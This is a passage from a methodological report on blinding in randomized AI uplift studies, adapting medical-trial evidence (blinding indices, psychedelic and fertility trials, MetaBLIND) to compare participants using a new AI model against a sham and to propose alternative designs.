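where D is the share of people who answer "don't know" and K compares the wrong guesses with the number expected by chance. In the example, D is 0.2. Of the 96 people who guessed, 30 were wrong (31%), when chance would give 50%, so K is (0.3125 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or −0.375. The index is (1 + 0.2 − 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.45. When both groups have equal numbers of guessers, as here, this is simply the share of all participants who did not guess correctly, 54 out of 120.

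A James index of 0.45 looks close to random guessing, even though the sham group guessed much better than chance. The index also rises with every "don't know" answer. If 85 of 100 people in each group answered "don't know" and the other 15 all guessed right, the index would be 0.85.

The James index can also be misleading when most people in both groups believe they got the real treatment. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalyzed, all 42 patients with real acupuncture thought it was real, and so did 19 of the 21 with the sham. The James index is 0.44, which suggests a failed blind, but the Bang indices are 1 for the real group and −0.81 for the sham group, which nearly cancel out. Researchers who use a sham AI tool and tell all participants they have the new model should hope for this pattern, because it means the two groups believe the same thing about their tool.

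The sum of the two Bang indices is more informative than either alone. In the worked example, half of the new-model group but only a fifth of the sham group think they have the new model. If a "don't know" counts as half a belief, the groups differ in average belief by 0.3, which is half the sum of the indices. If believing they have the new model raises participants' scores by 6 points out of 100, the failed blind adds about 1.8 points to the measured difference between the models. That would be tolerable if the difference were 14 points, but the indices do not measure how much belief raises scores.

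### When to ask, and why to ask for reasons

Suppose participants' only clue to which tool they had is whether they succeeded at the task, and that 60% of the new-model group and 30% of the sham group succeed. Everyone who succeeds guesses the new model, and everyone who fails guesses the sham. The Bang indices would be 0.20 for the new model and 0.40 for the sham, the same as in the example above.

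A fertility experiment shows people reasoning this way. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure that takes a small sample from the womb lining to try to make pregnancy more likely. The sham used the same thin tube but did not enter the womb. Among the women asked at the end, all nine in the real-procedure group who conceived guessed that they had the real procedure, compared with 29 of the 57 who did not conceive. In the sham group, five of the eight who conceived thought they had the real procedure, compared with 15 of the 62 who did not. The procedure had no detectable effect on pregnancy, so the women were inferring their treatment from a result it had not caused.

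Three letters in the BMJ, all titled *Turning a blind eye* (2004), object to late guesses for this reason. David Sackett, who had worked on an early trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone for preventing strokes, wrote that such guesses mix up failures of blinding with hunches about which treatment works. His colleagues had asked the trial's doctors to name each patient's drug. The doctors expected sulfinpyrazone to work better, so they assumed that patients who did well were taking it, but aspirin was more effective. Douglas Altman, Kenneth Schulz and David Moher also warned that results influence guesses. Stephen Senn went further, arguing that a good double-blind trial *should* unblind people, but only through the treatment's efficacy.

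The objection changed the rules for reporting trials. The 2001 version of CONSORT, a checklist for reporting medical trials, included an item on how researchers had evaluated the success of blinding, if they had done so. The 2010 version dropped this item, and the 2025 version did not restore it. EQUATOR Network's *20b. How blinding was achieved*, which explains the current version, gives much the same reason as Sackett for leaving it out. It still encourages researchers who test the blind to report the results in full, and suggests that testing before a trial may help to prevent unblinding.

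Few trials had followed the old advice to test the blind. *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs* (Sackett, 2007) cites two reviews in which only 2% and 8% of blinded trials had done so.

Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, think CONSORT was too quick to abandon checks of blinding. Because people act on what they believe, even mistaken guesses about who got which treatment can bias a trial if they differ between groups, though they do no harm if they are the same in both. Researchers can only find out whether the guesses differ by asking participants. Webster and colleagues recommend asking them why they made their guess as well as what it was.

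Asking participants why they guessed as they did can show whether the blind leaked or they inferred their group from their results. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, a 2026 trial, 26 patients on placebo correctly guessed that they were. Twelve gave lack of improvement as the reason, and another eight mentioned both lack of improvement and few or no side effects, so most of these guesses came at least partly from the outcome. By contrast, among the women who correctly guessed that they'd had the real fertility procedure and gave a reason, 64% cited the pain, so that sham had a flaw its designers might have fixed. An uplift study could treat "it kept refusing" as a sign of a leak and "my cells died" as a sign of an inference from results.

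An early guess avoids much of the ambiguity because there are few results to infer from. Researchers could ask for a guess at the end of the first session, before any experiment has succeeded or failed, and then every week or two. The protocol for the back-treatment trial *Lumbar Epidural Steroid Injections for Spinal Stenosis (LESS)* calls for a guess, a reason and a level of confidence at two weeks, five weeks and three months, and uses the two-week answers for the formal comparison.

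Early guesses about whether a chatbot is the sham are harder to interpret than early guesses about a pill, because participants start judging the answers in the first session. Later guesses also matter in a long study, because a belief that forms when a culture dies in week 3 can change how hard someone works in week 4, and so affect the final result.

Asking repeatedly may also make people suspicious. Lensen and colleagues therefore randomly assigned women to guess their group early or late. The early Bang indices were 0.60 for the real procedure and 0.19 for the sham, and the late ones were 0.41 and 0.27. The differences between early and late could be due to chance. Of those who guessed at both times, 75% gave the same answer. An uplift study could track the blind by asking a randomly chosen quarter of participants each week instead of asking everyone every week.

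Correcting the results for what people guessed can hide a real effect. *Treatment guesses in the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study* recommends including the guess in the analysis, and *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* proposes comparing treated and control participants who gave similar answers. But in the example of the perfect blind, everyone who guessed "new model" had succeeded and everyone who guessed "sham" had failed. Comparing people with the same guess would show no difference between the tools, although one doubled the success rate.

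This is also a reason for caution about an old trial of vitamin C for colds, which Webster and colleagues cite in favor of testing the blind. Vitamin C seemed to work, but the pills tasted sour and the placebo sweet, and participants who remained blinded did not benefit. Expectation may well explain the apparent benefit. But participants who worked out their treatment may have differed from the others in other ways, including how quickly they recovered.

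### What drug trials warn of

A blind can fail almost completely when a treatment has an unmistakable effect, as trials of psychedelic drugs show. *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression* compared psilocybin with niacin, a vitamin that can make the skin flush. A year later, 16 of 17 people in the psilocybin group and all 16 who answered in the niacin group correctly guessed which they had received, with average confidence of 9.5 and 9.0 out of 10. In a trial for alcohol use disorder, participants guessed their treatment correctly 93.6% of the time after one session and 94.7% after another, according to *Virtual reality and psychedelics*.

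Graders may also work out who got which treatment. On day 8, the depression trial's supposedly blinded rater guessed correctly for 12 of the 17 people on psilocybin and 15 of the 17 on niacin. A rater who interviews patients can infer a lot from how they are doing. Someone who grades written protocols in an uplift study may likewise recognize a chatbot's prose, so researchers should ask graders to guess too.

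Drug researchers have tried two remedies that resemble sham AI tools. The first is an active placebo, a drug that has side effects like those of the drug being tested but doesn't treat the illness. *Effect of psilocybin therapy on suicidal ideation, attempts, and deaths* reports that in an earlier psilocybin trial that used niacin for this purpose, staff identified the treatment in 28 of 29 cases. The sedative midazolam works better in ketamine trials, which Szigeti (2025), a psychedelics researcher, describes as adequately blinded with midazolam but unblinded with an inactive placebo.

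A sham has to match the specific treatment it stands in for. Blossom's *Blinding integrity in psychedelic research* reports that, in a comparison of psilocybin, MDMA and the stimulant methylphenidate, the stimulant disguised MDMA better than it disguised psilocybin. Measured unblinding was also lower when the researchers took into account how certain people were of their guesses. A sham AI tool that convinces participants in a biology study might similarly fail in a programming study, so researchers would have to test it again.

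The second remedy is a low dose. *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception* describes an experiment in which volunteers took a placebo, 10 micrograms of LSD and 20 micrograms in separate sessions. Asked right after each session, they correctly identified the placebo 63% of the time and the larger dose 61% of the time, when chance would give 33%. They identified the smaller dose 38% of the time, no better than chance. At the end of the study, when they could compare all their sessions, their overall accuracy rose from 54% to 64%. So a medium-strength treatment is hard to identify, but people get better at identifying treatments once they have tried the alternatives.

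Unequal blinding can also distort comparisons between trials. Szigeti told ConsultantLive that patients guess their treatment correctly about 90% to 95% of the time in psychedelic trials and about 60% of the time in antidepressant trials. Psychedelics had looked much more effective than antidepressants. To account for the difference in blinding, *Psychedelic Therapy vs Antidepressants for the Treatment of Depression* (2026) compared psychedelic trials with antidepressant trials in which patients knew what they were taking. The difference in effect was then only 0.3 points on a standard depression scale (95% interval −1.39 to 1.98). Comparing one AI model's uplift in an open trial with another's in a well-blinded trial would risk mistaking a difference in blinding for a difference in uplift.

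Psychedelic trials may get more than their share of criticism for failed blinding. Vanderijst, Faillie and colleagues (2026) point out that patients in other trials also often guess correctly which treatment they received, and that researchers outside the psychedelic field rarely check for this.

### Does it matter if people know?

A failed blind biases the result only if knowing the treatment changes the outcome, and the evidence that it does is weak. *Do treatment effects in randomised trials differ when using active placebo* (Cochrane, 2023) pooled trials that used both an active and an ordinary placebo. If side effects convince people that they have the real drug, and that belief helps, people on an active placebo should do better than those on an ordinary one. In 14 trials they did better by 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.20 better to 0.04 worse. In the five trials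 at the lowest risk of bias, the difference was 0.24 and statistically significant, but these were not typical clinical trials.

With the standard deviation of 20 points used in this report's examples, those differences would be 1.6 and 4.8 points. The smaller would hardly matter to an uplift study, but the larger would matter if the new model led the sham by only 8 or 10 points.

A larger study from 2025 found an even smaller effect. In *Impact of active placebo controls on estimated drug effects in randomized trials*, Laursen, Broager and colleagues compared trials of the same drugs that had used different types of placebo, with 727 trials in the main analysis. On average, drugs looked about 2% better against ordinary placebos than against active ones, measured as a ratio of odds ratios, with a 95% interval from 23% better to 24% worse. The effect also seemed to vary widely between treatments,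 and the researchers could not explain why.

The best-known evidence against worrying about blinding is the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020). Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues collected 142 meta-analyses, each of which pooled blinded and unblinded trials of a treatment. For each type of blinding, they divided the unblinded trials' odds ratio by that of the blinded trials. A ratio below 1 would mean that unblinded trials exaggerate benefits.

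| Who was not blinded | Who reported the outcome | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The patients themselves | 0.91 (0.61–1.34) |
| Patients | Blinded observers | 0.98 (0.69–1.39) |
| Observers | The observers, using judgment | 1.01 (0.86–1.18) |

None of these ratios differs clearly from 1. The second row is closest to an ordinary uplift study, in which participants know their group but graders don't. On a scale with a standard deviation of 20, its interval corresponds to a bias of up to about 4 points in either direction. This is evidence against large biases, but it can't rule out an expectancy effect of 2 or 3 points.

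There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on MetaBLIND. Moustgaard and colleagues classified trials by whether researchers had tried to blind people, not by whether the blinding had worked, so a trial in which everyone guessed who got which treatment would still count as blinded. The blinded and unblinded trials may also have differed in other ways. By contrast, in trials of dental and other oral treatments, *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* found effects 0.19 standard deviations larger when neither patients nor assessors were blinded. Lensen and colleagues also cite trials that randomly assigned people to blinded or unblinded conditions, which avoids comparing different trials, and these found inflated effects in the unblinded groups. Moustgaard and colleagues themselves recommend that researchers continue to blind trials.

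The averages are also weak evidence about tasks that depend on effort. A drug can lower blood pressure in someone who doubts it works, as long as they keep taking it, but a chatbot helps only if the participant keeps asking it questions and acts on the answers. Belief can therefore affect the result in more ways in an uplift study than in most of the trials Moustgaard and colleagues collected.

However, belief doesn't always change behavior, even when it could. Lensen and colleagues expected couples who thought they'd had the real procedure to try harder to conceive. If anything, those who thought they'd had the sham tried harder, though the difference was not statistically significant and relied on the couples' own diaries. Demoralization and rivalry can also distort individual trials in opposite directions and so cancel out in an average like MetaBLIND's.

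### Designs for when the blind is likely to fail

If a pilot shows that participants will see through the sham, researchers have several alternatives. The table shows what each could measure in the invented example from the start of this report. In that example, people score 40 with only the internet, 46 with a sham they take for the new model, and 60 with the new model. The figures assume a standard deviation of 20 points, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

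| Design | What it recovers | What it leaves out | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open participants, blinded graders | Total effect of access (20 points) | How much is due to belief | 32 |
| The same, with measured expectations | Total effect, and how far expectations differ | What the difference in expectations is worth | 32 |
| Short tasks with a sham | The new model's lead over the sham (14 points) | Anything that builds up over weeks | 65 |
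| Several model strengths | The rise from the weakest to the strongest model (14 points) | A direct measure of belief or residual help | About 118 |
| Balanced placebo design | Effect of the tool (12 points) | Total effect of access | 89 |
| | Effect of belief (4 points) | | 800 |
| | Interaction (4 points) | | 3,200 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, which would raise all these numbers by about 70%.

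The balanced placebo design, which psychologists have used to separate the effects of alcohol from the effects of thinking one has drunk it, crosses the tool with what people are told:

| | Told "new model" | Told "old model" |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 60 | 54 |
| Sham | 46 | 44 |

Averaged over both labels, the tool adds 12 points (57 against 45). Averaged over both tools, the label adds 4 (53 against 49). The interaction, which needs both a good model and a confident user, is 4 points, as before. This is the only design in the table that estimates all three effects. Measuring the total effect of access would also require an internet-only group.

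The tool's effect is cheap to measure because every participant contributes to the estimate, but the effect of belief is small and so takes more participants to detect. At the wet-lab trial's cost of about $12,400 per participant, 800 people would cost nearly $10 million, and the 3,200 needed to detect an interaction between tool and belief would cost about $40 million. The design also involves deceiving half the participants.

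This design still needs credible labels, but it can tolerate some disbelief. Suppose the "new model" label raises the share of people who think they have the new model by 50 percentage points instead of 100. The measured effect of the label would fall from 4 points to about 2, and researchers could divide by 0.5 to recover the 4. This is sounder than sorting people by their guesses because chance decides who gets which label, though it assumes that the label affects scores only through that belief. The trial would also need four times as many participants to detect 2 points as to detect 4.

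If a trial uses models of several strengths, no single sham has to be convincing. Researchers might randomly assign people to four models, from weak to strong, and truthfully tell everyone that the study compares several models. A participant who finds her model mediocre can't easily tell whether it is the second best or the third. *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study to Identify a Subperceptual Dose* used a similar idea in a psilocybin trial. The researchers told volunteers that they might receive a placebo or any of five drugs, but gave them only psilocybin or the placebo. A study with four models could create the same uncertainty without deceiving participants.

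If scores rise steadily with the strength of the model, the models' help is the likely explanation, though participants with the strongest model may also be the most confident. Researchers could fit a line to the scores, extend it down to a model that gives no help, and compare that point with the internet-only group to estimate roughly how much participants' belief in the model adds to their scores. However, with about 30 people on each of four models evenly spaced in strength, the 95% interval for that point would extend about 9 points either side. This method also requires a good measure of strength, and Bean and colleagues found that a model's own test results did not predict how well its users did.

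Measuring expectations takes only a few minutes per participant. Researchers should ask participants how much they expect AI to help before assigning them to groups, then ask how much they expect their own tool to help after assignment. Researchers can safely adjust for the first answer because the assignment can't have influenced it. The second shows how far expectations differ between groups, but correcting for it raises the same problem as correcting for guesses. A small difference in expectations is unlikely to explain a large gap in scores, but if the difference is large, researchers still won't know how much of the gap it caused.

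Participants can finish a short task before they see enough clues to identify their model. A study could divide a long project into one-hour pieces, such as planning a step or diagnosing a failed experiment from a written description, and give each piece to different people, so that nobody could compare models as the LSD volunteers compared their sessions. However, persistence matters little in short tasks, and it is probably the main way belief affects a long project. Such a study could measure what the new model adds when beliefs are equal, but not whether confidence keeps someone working for eight weeks.

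The simplest design blinds only the graders and lets participants know what they have, as Hong and colleagues did. The EQUATOR Network recommends blinding assessors when participants cannot be blinded. This design measures the total effect of access, but that includes any effect of knowing one was assigned to the control group. Lensen and colleagues describe fertility trials that some of them had run without a sham because they thought one unnecessary. More people in the control group broke the protocol, some withdrew because they were unhappy with their assignment, and 8 of 674 paid for the procedure elsewhere. In an uplift study, control participants could similarly get access by opening a chatbot on their phones.
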